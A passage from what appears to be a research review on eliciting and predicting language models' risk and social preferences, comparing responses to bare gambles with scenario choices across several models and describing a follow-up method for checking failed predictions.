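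Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios already provide a partial test. Responses to bare gambles predicted nearly all the scenario choices of the newer Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, but these models were so close to risk neutral that the expected-value rule would have predicted their choices almost as well. Opus 5 departed from that rule more often, and predictions based on its responses to bare gambles frequently failed.

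*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design for games with other players. The researchers estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, using only answers to direct questions. They then used these estimates to predict the outcomes of each game's final round, where planning ahead no longer mattered. The most consistent errors were in the predictions of the models' own payoffs.

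When a prediction fails, the researcher can use choices between two sure amounts to check whether the model values the new outcome as assumed. If it does, the researcher should next add or remove a duty or a later consequence while keeping the odds fixed. A large change in the answers would mean that the original amounts left out something that affected the model's choices, and the researcher should describe the outcomes more fully before fitting the functions again.
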